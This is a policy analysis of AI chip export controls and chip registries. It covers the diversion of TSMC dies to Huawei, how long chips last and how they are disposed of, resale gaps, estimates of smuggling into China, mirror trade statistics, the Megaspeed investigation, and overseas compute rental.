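TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei in September 2020, after the United States extended its export controls to foreign-made chips. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made. The die matched a design that TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

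Estimates of the quantity vary, partly because people count different things. Blablová and Rahman estimate that TSMC shipped more than 2 million Ascend 910B logic dies to Huawei shell companies. CSIS refers to more than 2 million "chips" that Huawei allegedly obtained through front companies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND think tank, put the number close to 3 million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two of these dies, so 2 million dies would make at most 1 million 910Cs, and fewer after losses in packaging.

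Even the lower estimate of 2 million diverted dies could have supplied ten years of Huawei's Ascend 910B production at the 2024 rate, which was reportedly 200,000 accelerators. It was still a small order for TSMC. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, so 2 million dies would take at least 25,000 wafers, or about 0.2% of the around 13 million wafers TSMC shipped in 2024.

TSMC says that it complied with the rules. When Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025, the company was under US investigation and faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion. TSMC said in its annual report for 2024 that its place in the supply chain limited what it could know about the final users of its chips. A contract factory does have limited knowledge of final users, because it ships dies to the customer who ordered them. But TSMC also had the design files, and an accelerator as large as the Ascend was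 an unusual order for a customer of Sophgo's size.

The Sophgo case weakens the claim that concentration makes chips traceable. TSMC made all the dies and could presumably have identified each one, but millions still went to a prohibited user. A registry would have listed them as Sophgo's property. Concentration was more useful afterwards, because investigators with a single die knew TSMC had made it, and TSMC could look up who had ordered it. They could then stop later shipments, but the dies already in China stayed there.

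The case also shows why a registry shouldn't begin at packaging. The dies apparently left TSMC without memory, and companies in China finished the chips. A January 2025 BIS rule addresses this gap by presuming that any logic chip made with a reasonably modern process is a controlled AI chip. The factory can overcome that presumption in only a few ways, such as when the designer is on an approved list or an approved packager confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The initial lists named a few dozen designers and packagers. The rule makes a front company's job harder because a packager outside its control has to examine the product, but it still depends on honest packagers and careful checks of new designers.

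### Chips made in China

Huawei can also have chips made in China, where SMIC now manufactures most of them. No American or allied registry would receive SMIC's records. Huawei was reportedly aiming for 400,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, twice its 2024 output. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C alone in 2026. Actual output may be lower than planned.

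Blablová and Rahman thought production would remain difficult. They reported that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% at TSMC on a similar process. On their figures, Huawei's 910C has about a third of the peak speed of a B200 and about three-quarters that of an H100. If Huawei met its 2026 target of 600,000 chips, they would match the peak speed of about 450,000 H100s. That is a small part of world supply, but on paper it would fill four clusters, each equivalent to 100,000 H100s. In practice, many Chinese developers share the supply, and defects make large clusters hard to run.

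Market shares are a poor measure of how quickly this is changing. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, yet China's three largest contract chipmakers together had only 8.5% of the world market, below their peak of about 9.7% in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). Most of these companies' revenue comes from ordinary chips, so it could stay flat while accelerator production grew rapidly.

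Memory supply may limit Huawei more than SMIC does. CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary computer memory, had 9% of that market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7% a quarter earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) quotes an analyst who says the key question is how aggressively CXMT will use money from its stock market listing to expand into products including HBM. If CXMT can make HBM in volume, the sales of the three established memory makers will become a less reliable way to check the world's stock of accelerators.

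Outsiders could still estimate SMIC's capacity to make advanced chips, because SMIC uses older ASML machines and ASML knows how many it sold. The number of machines and their typical speed would give a range, but not the chips' serial numbers or owners. Governments could therefore only estimate the total number of these chips, much as inspectors estimate the plutonium in a reprocessing plant.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production limits and a global registry with a custody record for each chip. Controls would apply at fabrication, distribution and user access. The system could cover SMIC only if China joined and let others check its records. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they don't assume the political will exists.

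CSIS also warns that tracking requirements might themselves drive customers away from American chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. CSIS thinks buyers elsewhere might also turn to suppliers in countries such as France, Germany or Israel, whose products would seem more neutral. A registry that began at TSMC would lose track of fewer chips than this suggests, because a French or Israeli designer would most likely still rely on TSMC to make its most advanced chips. The registry would not cover customers who switched to Huawei.

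## Working life, wear and disposal

If TSMC began registering every die tomorrow, the registry would still miss the roughly 20 million leading AI chips that already exist. How long that gap would matter depends on how long those chips last, which can mean three things. A good's physical life is how long it works. Its economic life ends when nobody will pay to buy it or keep it running. Its strategic life is how long it can still do what made governments want to control it.

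Plutonium can physically last far longer than its economic life. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so only about 0.14% of it decays in 50 years, but its economic life may already be over. Britain has about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, and in January 2025 the government decided to lock it into a stable solid for burial instead of using it as reactor fuel. It has to be guarded until it is buried.

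A well-kept rifle can stay usable, valuable and dangerous for a century. Under the UN's tracing instrument, states should keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records for at least 20, so a rifle can still work long after its records have been discarded. Portable missiles age faster because their batteries and propellant deteriorate.

Medicines are much easier to trace. A pack can't lawfully be sold after its expiry date, usually within five years of manufacture, although the contents often last longer. When the US government tested 122 stockpiled drugs, 88% of the batches were still good at least a year after expiry. EU rules allow a pack's record to be deleted from the verification database one year after expiry or five years after release, whichever is later.

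Metals last indefinitely but change form. A refiner can melt old jewellery together with newly mined gold, and nobody can tell afterwards which gold came from which source. American disclosure rules treat recycled metal as conflict-free, which gives a smuggler a reason to describe new gold as scrap.

AI chips have no expiry date, and most of them probably still work when their owners retire them.

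### How often chips fail

The best public evidence on replacements comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analysed its error logs and repair history in *Story of Two GPUs*. Staff replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days because they would not start, and two of 608 H100s over 146 days because of memory faults that the chips' own repair mechanism couldn't fix. That is six replacements in 11.7 million hours of service (about 1,340 chip-years), which gives the annual rate of 0.45% that Avellar and Grunewald cite.

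A count of six is small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16% to 1% a year. Delta's chips were also fairly lightly used, with the A100s busy only 51% of the time and the H100s 41%. The count also leaves out the testing period before Delta opened, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced faulty hardware. An owner installing new chips should therefore expect an early failure rate above 0.45% a year.

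The rate is also a poor guide to how long a chip can last. If it stayed constant, half of Delta's chips would still be working after 150 years, which is implausible. Engineers expect failures to be common at first, rare for some years and common again as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues saw the early drop but no clear trend after that, so Delta's A100s had apparently not begun to wear out.

Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. GPUs or their memory caused about half of the interruptions, according to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. That is about 210 faults in 2,400 chip-years, or 9% a year, roughly twenty times Delta's replacement rate.

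The two figures measure different things. Meta's counts faults that interrupted the work, many of which don't require a new chip. An earlier version of the Delta study, also called *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), describes what happens after a serious error. Operators let other jobs on the affected server finish, then restart it and run a health check. If the server passes, it returns to service with the same chips. Somebody replaces the GPU only if the restart fails. In one case on Delta, a memory error killed a user's job and put the server out of service for 19 hours, after which it accepted new jobs.

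Delta's logs contain 16,642 critical errors, or about 12 per chip per year, compared with six replacements. Nearly two-thirds were errors in managing memory addresses, which a user's faulty program can cause even on a working chip.

A regulator has to know which failure rate an owner is using. A site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year at Delta's rate. At Meta's rate, it would replace nearly 900 if every fault led to a replacement. An owner who reported 500 dead chips in a year would appear to be smuggling if judged by Delta's rate, but 500 is well below the number expected at Meta's. Chipmakers could narrow the range because they know how many modules customers return under warranty, but they rarely publish such figures.

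### Why owners retire working chips

Since so few chips break, their working life depends mostly on money. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, say that data centres typically retire GPUs after about three years, roughly the length of the warranty. Public laboratories keep them longer. At Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, GPUs do intensive work for five to six years, busy 85% to 94% of the time, and then lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), which assumes a total life of ten years. This is good evidence that chips can survive hard use for much longer than three years.

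Investors argue about the economic life of chips because it affects reported profits. A company spreads the cost of a chip over the years it expects to use it, so a $30,000 accelerator costs $5,000 a year over six years but $10,000 a year over three. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. That November the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of overstating their profits by assuming that chips stay useful for too long, given that Nvidia releases better ones every two or three years.

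*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) accepts that AI hardware may have a short economic life but considers the worry overblown, because a new data centre typically earns back its cost within a few quarters. Even if demand holds up and that remains true, it doesn't tell us how long the chips will stay in use. An owner who has already recovered the cost can afford to sell them cheaply.

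Evidence from users favours the longer estimates. In November 2025 CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, told investors that a customer had renewed a large H100 contract at a price within 5% of the original. The A100 came out in 2020, yet in October 2026 A100 servers were still the default choice for GPU jobs on Delta, a supercomputer used by academics. ACCESS's *Delta GPU*, a status page for researchers, gave an average wait of 5.1 hours over the previous 30 days. The queue suggests that six-year-old chips are still useful, but it doesn't show whether they are profitable, because academics don't pay market prices for Delta.

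Cao and colleagues built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, a chip Nvidia released in 2017 that now sells for about $60, and served language models on it for a year. A V100 has too little memory to hold a large model, so they split Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama into as many as 80 stages and passed the work from chip to chip. They tested used chips before installing them, rejected the bad ones and kept 10% extra to cover failures. The cluster would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026, compared with $600,000 for a server with eight B200s.

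The V100s used far more energy for each word they produced, and Cao and colleagues conclude that such a cluster makes financial sense only where power is cheap. A cloud company with limited power and floor space will therefore replace chips that still work. A buyer who can't legally get new ones may be glad to pay the higher electricity bill, so a chip can remain strategically useful long after its American owner has written it off.

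The V100 is too slow for US chip controls to cover, but the same thing will happen to the A100 and H100. The largest training runs keep growing, so an old chip contributes less and less to them, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a given job needs. An H100 may become useless for building the most advanced models while remaining good enough to run a dangerous one.

### What lifespan does to a registry

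Suppose that buyers install A new chips every year and that each chip stays in use for L years. After L years, the oldest chips leave as fast as new ones arrive, and the number in use settles at:

stock = A × L

At an illustrative 10 million new chips a year, inspectors would have to follow 40 million chips if chips last four years and 80 million if they last eight. With an eight-year life, chips sold before the registry began would also stay in use twice as long.

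| Years since registry began | Unregistered, four-year life | Unregistered, eight-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 million (100%) | 80 million (100%) |
| 2 | 20 million (50%) | 60 million (75%) |
| 4 | None | 40 million (50%) |
| 8 | None | None |

In practice, chips don't all retire at the same age, so a few old ones would remain in use for longer. But production is growing, which makes older chips a smaller share of the total. If sales doubled every year, the total in use would be less than twice the latest year's sales, whether chips lasted four years or eight. A registry would then cover at least three-quarters of all chips after two years.

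Guns are much harder to bring under a register because they last so long. The Small Arms Survey estimated that American civilians had 393 million of them in 2017. If the United States registered every new gun from now on, at about 10 million a year, the register would list 80 million after eight years. Hardly any of the old guns would have worn out by then, so it would cover only about one gun in six. If authorities miss a gun's first sale, the gun may not wear out for several generations.

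Governments could wait for existing chips to wear out, but those years may be the ones that matter most. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would instead give its members 120 days to find their existing chip clusters, list them and move them into monitored sites. Afterwards, members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, even within one country. A government could probably find the big cloud companies' chips within 120 days, but it would have much more trouble finding a few servers that a reseller sold three years ago to a company that no longer exists.

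An export agency such as BIS can't order foreign owners to declare old chips, but it could make registration a condition of something they want, such as a warranty repair or permission to buy more. Honest owners would have little reason to refuse. To look for the undeclared chips, investigators could start with the factory's list of dies and subtract every chip declared or recorded as destroyed. The remainder would include smuggled chips, but also many that were scrapped without a record. Unless owners document disposal, the remainder will never reach zero, even after every smuggled chip has stopped working.

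### Dead chips that come back

When an owner tells a registry that a chip has failed, the registry stops tracking it, so a smuggler can benefit from a false report. Even a report that is true when the owner makes it may not stay true, because some failed hardware can be repaired or reused. A module that won't start may have a failed power component that a workshop can replace for a small fraction of the price of a new module. A chip with faulty memory may be unacceptable in a large training run but tolerable to someone who tests used hardware and keeps spares, as Cao and colleagues did.

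In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China were already repairing Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from sale there. One company said it handled up to 500 a month. At Delta's replacement rate, it would take a fleet of 1.3 million chips to need that many repairs, so the company's customers must have chips that break down far more often than Delta's, perhaps because they run day and night.

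Certificates from a recycler may also be unreliable. Apple sued the Canadian recycler GEEP, alleging that it resold more than 100,000 iPhones, iPads and watches it had agreed to take apart. GEEP blamed rogue employees. Apple found out partly because many of the devices were still connecting to mobile networks, whereas a resold accelerator in a private data centre may never send any signal to its manufacturer.

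Several proposals would therefore require someone to check that chips reported as out of use really are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls for "verified decommissioning" of any chip that an owner declares inoperable or obsolete, and compares this to the disposal of nuclear and chemical materials, but doesn't describe how it would work. The draft treaty is more specific. It would count broken and surplus chips as working until its inspectorate had certified their destruction, and would forbid members to destroy chips without oversight. This puts the burden of proof on the owner, which seems right, since an inspector can't easily prove that a missing chip still exists.

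Nuclear safeguards follow the same principle. Calling material waste doesn't end the IAEA's accounting for it, which stops only after a plant has consumed the material, diluted it until it has no further nuclear use, or made it impractical to recover. Arms control offers a model for the destruction itself. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles while each side's inspectors watched the other.

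When rules cover only one part of a gun, the other parts can be sold and reused. US law treats a gun's frame or receiver as the firearm. In December 2023 the New York Times reported that companies hired by police forces to destroy guns were crushing that part and selling the rest as kits, which needed only a new receiver. The equivalent mistake with a chip would be to cut up the circuit board that carries the serial number but leave the package intact, because a workshop can solder the package to another board. The inspector therefore has to see the die and its memory crushed.

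She also has to know which chip is being destroyed, or an owner could hand over a cheap old one and keep the H100. If the test port still responds, she can read the ECID and match it to the registry. If the chip is dead, she may have only the text on the package, which is easy to forge, so a laboratory might need to examine a sample before the chips are crushed. Nobody can reassemble a shredded die, so shredding a chip is more final than diluting uranium, which can be enriched again.

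*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a gentler option for chips that are out of use. Chips can't run without racks, cooling and network equipment, so an owner could show inspectors that they are idle by stacking them on a table in plain view. This would cost almost nothing, but returning the chips to the racks would cost just as little, so the method works only while someone keeps watching them.

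Destroying every retired chip would be expensive and wasteful. In the example with 10 million new chips a year and a four-year life, 10 million leave service each year, but at Delta's rate only about 180,000 of those have failed. The rest still work, and a university or small company could use them. A registry could let owners sell working chips to registered buyers and require witnessed destruction only for chips that owners report as dead.

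## Resale, rental and the scale of smuggling

A chip registry stays accurate only if someone reports every resale. If sellers reported 90% of resales, the registry would have a complete history for only 73% of the chips that had been resold three times (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The figure would be much lower for smuggled chips, because the people who don't report sales are mostly those with something to hide.

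A manufacturer's record of where its hardware went can end at the first resale. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), a rack with 72 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, matched the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer, which had lawfully received it as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had signed agreements that barred resale to restricted destinations, but it had to ask the customer what happened after delivery. Somebody evidently moved the rack to China despite its weight and liquid cooling.

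Until November 2026, a Malaysian company could generally resell a chip to another Malaysian company without telling BIS. BIS then began to require licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for transfers within those countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports must give the parties, product, quantity and date, but apparently not serial numbers, so BIS would know how many chips were transferred but not which ones. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers, which suggests that his government doesn't have a full list.

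### Second-hand guns, medicines, minerals and plutonium

Private gun sales in the United States leave a similar gap. Federal law requires a licensed dealer to record each sale and check the buyer's background, but an owner who sells a gun only occasionally has to do neither. In a 2015 survey by researchers at Northeastern and Harvard universities, 22% of gun owners who had acquired a gun in the previous two years said they had done so without a background check. A police trace therefore usually ends with the first retail buyer, and detectives have to ask that person where the gun went. California requires most private sales to go through a licensed dealer, who records them. A chip registry could copy this rule, but owners in dozens of countries would have to agree to it.

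Medicines aren't supposed to be resold once a patient has them, but some are. In a lawsuit that became public in 2022, the American drug maker Gilead alleged that unauthorised distributors had sold pharmacies more than 85,000 bottles of counterfeit or tampered HIV medicine, worth about $250 million. Dealers had bought some of the bottles from patients, and forged documents hid where the bottles came from. Europe's system would probably detect a pack resold this way, because its code would already be inactive. In a chip registry, a second owner wouldn't be a warning sign, because owners often resell chips lawfully.

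Mineral smugglers can avoid forging papers for each sack by mixing their ore with somebody else's. After the M23 rebel group took the mines around Rubaya, in eastern Congo, in 2024, UN investigators reported that traders had smuggled at least 150 tonnes of tantalum ore into Rwanda and mixed it with Rwandan production. At roughly $50 per kilogram, that ore was worth about $7.5 million, the price of 14 of Nvidia's B300 servers. Gold is even easier to mix, but chips don't blend in this way. An inspector with the right list can still pick out 100 smuggled chips in a hall with 10,000 lawful ones.

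Plutonium and highly enriched uranium have almost no open market. Authorities have reported only a few dozen seizures since the early 1990s, mostly of a few grams, and in several cases the buyer was an undercover police officer. A private offer to sell plutonium is enough to start an investigation, while offers to sell used H100s are routine.

### The market inside China

Selling restricted Nvidia chips isn't illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI. The trade breaks American law, and sometimes the law of a country along the route, so a trader in Shenzhen can advertise openly once the chips have arrived. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

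CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 processors and those for cards averaged 400. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and several brokers may be advertising the same chips.

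Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though the premium on a particular order can be hard to work out. Its data include three large orders of H100s that sold for about $48,000, $50,000 and $51,500 per chip. Epoch AI lists the normal price as $37,500 per chip for the cheapest order and about $25,000 for the most expensive, perhaps because only some of its normal prices include the server. As a result, similar sale prices give premiums of 28% and over 100%. Complete servers are easier to compare. Reuters reported in April 2026 that a B300 server cost about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States, a premium of 82%.

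CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. That is about two and a half times the roughly $55 million a year that BIS had for enforcing export controls.

Chinese companies may have enough computing power even when chips are expensive to buy. A September 2024 Financial Times article, cited by CNAS, reported that Nvidia's chips rented for less in China than in the United States. In the same article, a start-up founder guessed that China already had more than 100,000 H100s.

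### Estimating the total

In April 2026 Epoch AI published the most detailed public estimate of how much computing power smugglers had brought into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median is roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. It corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips, which would fill fewer than 1,000 shipping containers over two years if shipped in eight-chip servers.

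Smugglers have to divert a chip from its lawful owner or seller, and then they usually sell it to somebody in China. Epoch AI made two separate estimates of the total smuggled, one based on each step.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with a database of cases from indictments and news reports. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the cloud company Megaspeed (111,000) account for 89% of that total. Epoch AI then reduces the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Finally, it scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

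Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling depends most on the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that journalists and investigators have found. It assumes a rate of about 25%, with a plausible range of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI draws on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects detection to be easier than for other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler can expose earlier shipments.

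The estimated total depends heavily on this assumption. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China and made up 80% of all smuggling, the total would be about 190,000. At 25% it would be 600,000, and at 10% it would be 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full calculation gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. With 75 sellers, the market would handle 15,000 chips a year if each sold 200, and 900,000 if each sold 12,000. Both totals are unlikely in the model because sellers vary in size. Epoch AI also allows for larger sales between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times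 reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips entered China in those months, and that one company sold about $400 million of them.

Some buyers arrange their own smuggling instead of using a dealer whom a reporter could find. To account for them, Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and scales up its total. The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 and an even wider interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

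Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from them, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because both estimates have a long tail of very high values, which pulls the average up. Averaging also narrowed the interval, which would be fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates were independent. Epoch AI thinks some of the same chips are probably in both sets of evidence, so the published interval may somewhat understate the true uncertainty.

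CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers moved around 140,000 chips to China in 2024. It modelled shell companies that buy small numbers of chips from resellers, and real cloud companies that order large numbers and pass some on. Its median estimate was that smuggled chips made up 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter about Chinese technology, added its own estimate for 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

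| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is higher than CNAS's because ChinaTalk counted every smuggled chip as one H100-equivalent, although some were older A100s. Epoch AI's total is higher mostly because Epoch assumes about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

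The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI's resale model borrowed from it, so a mistake by CNAS about the number or size of sellers could affect all three. New evidence can also change the results substantially. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after the Super Micro indictment, and similar cases may remain undiscovered.

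Nvidia has been far more sceptical, claiming that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. That can no longer be literally true, because defendants have admitted smuggling its chips. In November 2026 the US government said it had charged 17 people in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. It is easier to argue that smuggling is small compared with Nvidia's sales, since even Epoch AI's median estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. But export controls are meant to limit China's computing power, and the same chips make up about a third of that.

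### Comparing two countries' trade records

Analysts can look for signs of smuggling in customs statistics without finding sellers or catching smugglers. A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear twice, as a Malaysian export and as a Chinese import. Analysts call the two sets of records mirror statistics and look for gaps between them. In the server trade that Epoch AI examined for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.2 billion more in imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in exports to China.

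Smuggling could produce a gap in this direction because the importer has less to hide than the exporter. Owning the chips is legal in China, so the importer can declare them truthfully, but anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia has needed a permit since 2025, even if the chips are only passing through. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with AI chips in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur airport. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that the papers described them as computer parts. In October officers seized 30 more at the airport, declared as electric components, and linked both shipments to one syndicate, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). A false description puts the servers' value under another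 category in Malaysia's export statistics, so it is left out of a comparison of server exports.

At $300,000 to $550,000 per eight-chip server, $3.2 billion would buy between 47,000 and 85,000 chips. That is 10% to 18% of Epoch AI's median estimate, a plausible share for one route among several.

The gap may also have innocent causes. China generally attributes an import to the country where the product was made, while an exporting country records the last destination it knows of. If a factory in Malaysia sold a server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who resold it in Shanghai, China would record an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong. Goods in transit through a free trade zone may not count as Malaysian exports. The customs categories are also broad. Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from about $400 million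 a year earlier, as Tom's Hardware reported, but not all of those machines were AI servers.

Gold shows how mirror statistics can both help and mislead. In 2019 Reuters compared the trade records of the United Arab Emirates with those of African countries for 2016. The Emirates had recorded $15.1 billion of gold imports from Africa. For the 21 African countries that had published figures for this trade, the Emirates recorded $3.9 billion more in imports than those countries recorded in exports. Large mining companies told Reuters that they didn't send gold to the Emirates, so much of the gold probably came from small, informal mines and was smuggled out.

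In 2016 the UN's trade agency, UNCTAD, raised a false alarm when it reported that gold worth tens of billions of dollars had left South Africa without appearing properly in the country's export records. Critics pointed out that South Africa had recorded most of its gold exports in a total that didn't name the destinations, so the gold was missing only from the country-by-country figures. To rule out a similar explanation for servers, investigators would need records of individual shipments from both Malaysia and China.

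Such records exist, but they show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched shipping data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so its method misses chips shipped under vague labels such as "computer parts".

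### The Megaspeed inventory

Megaspeed accounts for about 39% of the alleged smuggling in Epoch AI's database, but the case against it rests largely on a gap between the chips it imported and those counted at its sites. The company, founded in 2023 and based in Singapore, rents out computing power in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, as part of purchases worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs.

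This is a material balance like the ones that nuclear inspectors calculate. Megaspeed started with no stock, so:

MUF = 0 + 136,000 − shipments − 86,000 = 50,000 − shipments

The gap of 50,000 GPUs is a good reason to investigate Megaspeed, but it doesn't show where the chips went. Megaspeed could have lawfully sold or returned them, and some could have been in a warehouse, in transit, or delivered after Nvidia's count. The two figures are also comparable only if they use the same unit, and Nvidia has sometimes counted dies as GPUs. Investigators could settle most of these questions with a list of serial numbers for all 136,000 GPUs. Because the gap doesn't show where the chips went, Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 reached China.

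In early 2026, at the FBI's request, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary for some of the hardware. They found server racks that had apparently never been unpacked, but no GPUs. This account comes from one unnamed Indonesian official in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). Trade data provide firmer evidence that chips had entered the country. According to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026), Reuters reviewed data showing that the subsidiary had imported H100s and related components between 2024 and 2026.

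The official also claimed that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators thought much of it had continued to China, possibly by private jet. A private jet could not easily have carried enough chips to account for a gap of 50,000. That many chips would weigh about 1,050 tonnes in eight-chip servers of 168 kg each. A large business jet carries perhaps three tonnes, so it would need about 350 flights. Bare modules weigh roughly 1.2 kg each, so 50,000 of them would weigh 60 tonnes and need about 20 flights, but somebody would first have had to remove them from thousands of servers.

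Hindustan Times' *Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at US request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June they inspected the company with Singaporean officers. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but as of mid-November 2026 it had announced no charges.

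Singapore is investigating Megaspeed and six people. According to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*, Singapore police looked into suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found too little evidence that the former chief executive had committed an offence, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. The Rakyat Post reports that financing documents linked the rack found in Shanghai to a facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive. That rack held only 72 chips, and Gigabyte hasn't named the Malaysian customer that received it.

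### Renting a chip in another country

A Chinese company may not need to smuggle chips if it can use them abroad. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to train AI models on Nvidia servers in Malaysian data centres and take the finished models home. Tom's Hardware reports that their company had previously rented servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to register a local entity. The rental records would therefore have named a Malaysian tenant, and because the servers never moved, they could have passed every inspection.

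ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents outside China, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. The range is 600,000 to 1.8 million, and ChinaTalk considers this estimate its least certain because cloud companies don't reveal how much they rent to Chinese customers. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed such rentals when the estimate was written.

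These chips are probably more useful for large-scale training than ChinaTalk suggests. ChinaTalk doubts their usefulness on the grounds that signals take too long to travel between China and the data centre. The chips in a training run have to exchange results with one another very quickly, but the engineers can be far away, and somebody can bring the data by plane. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

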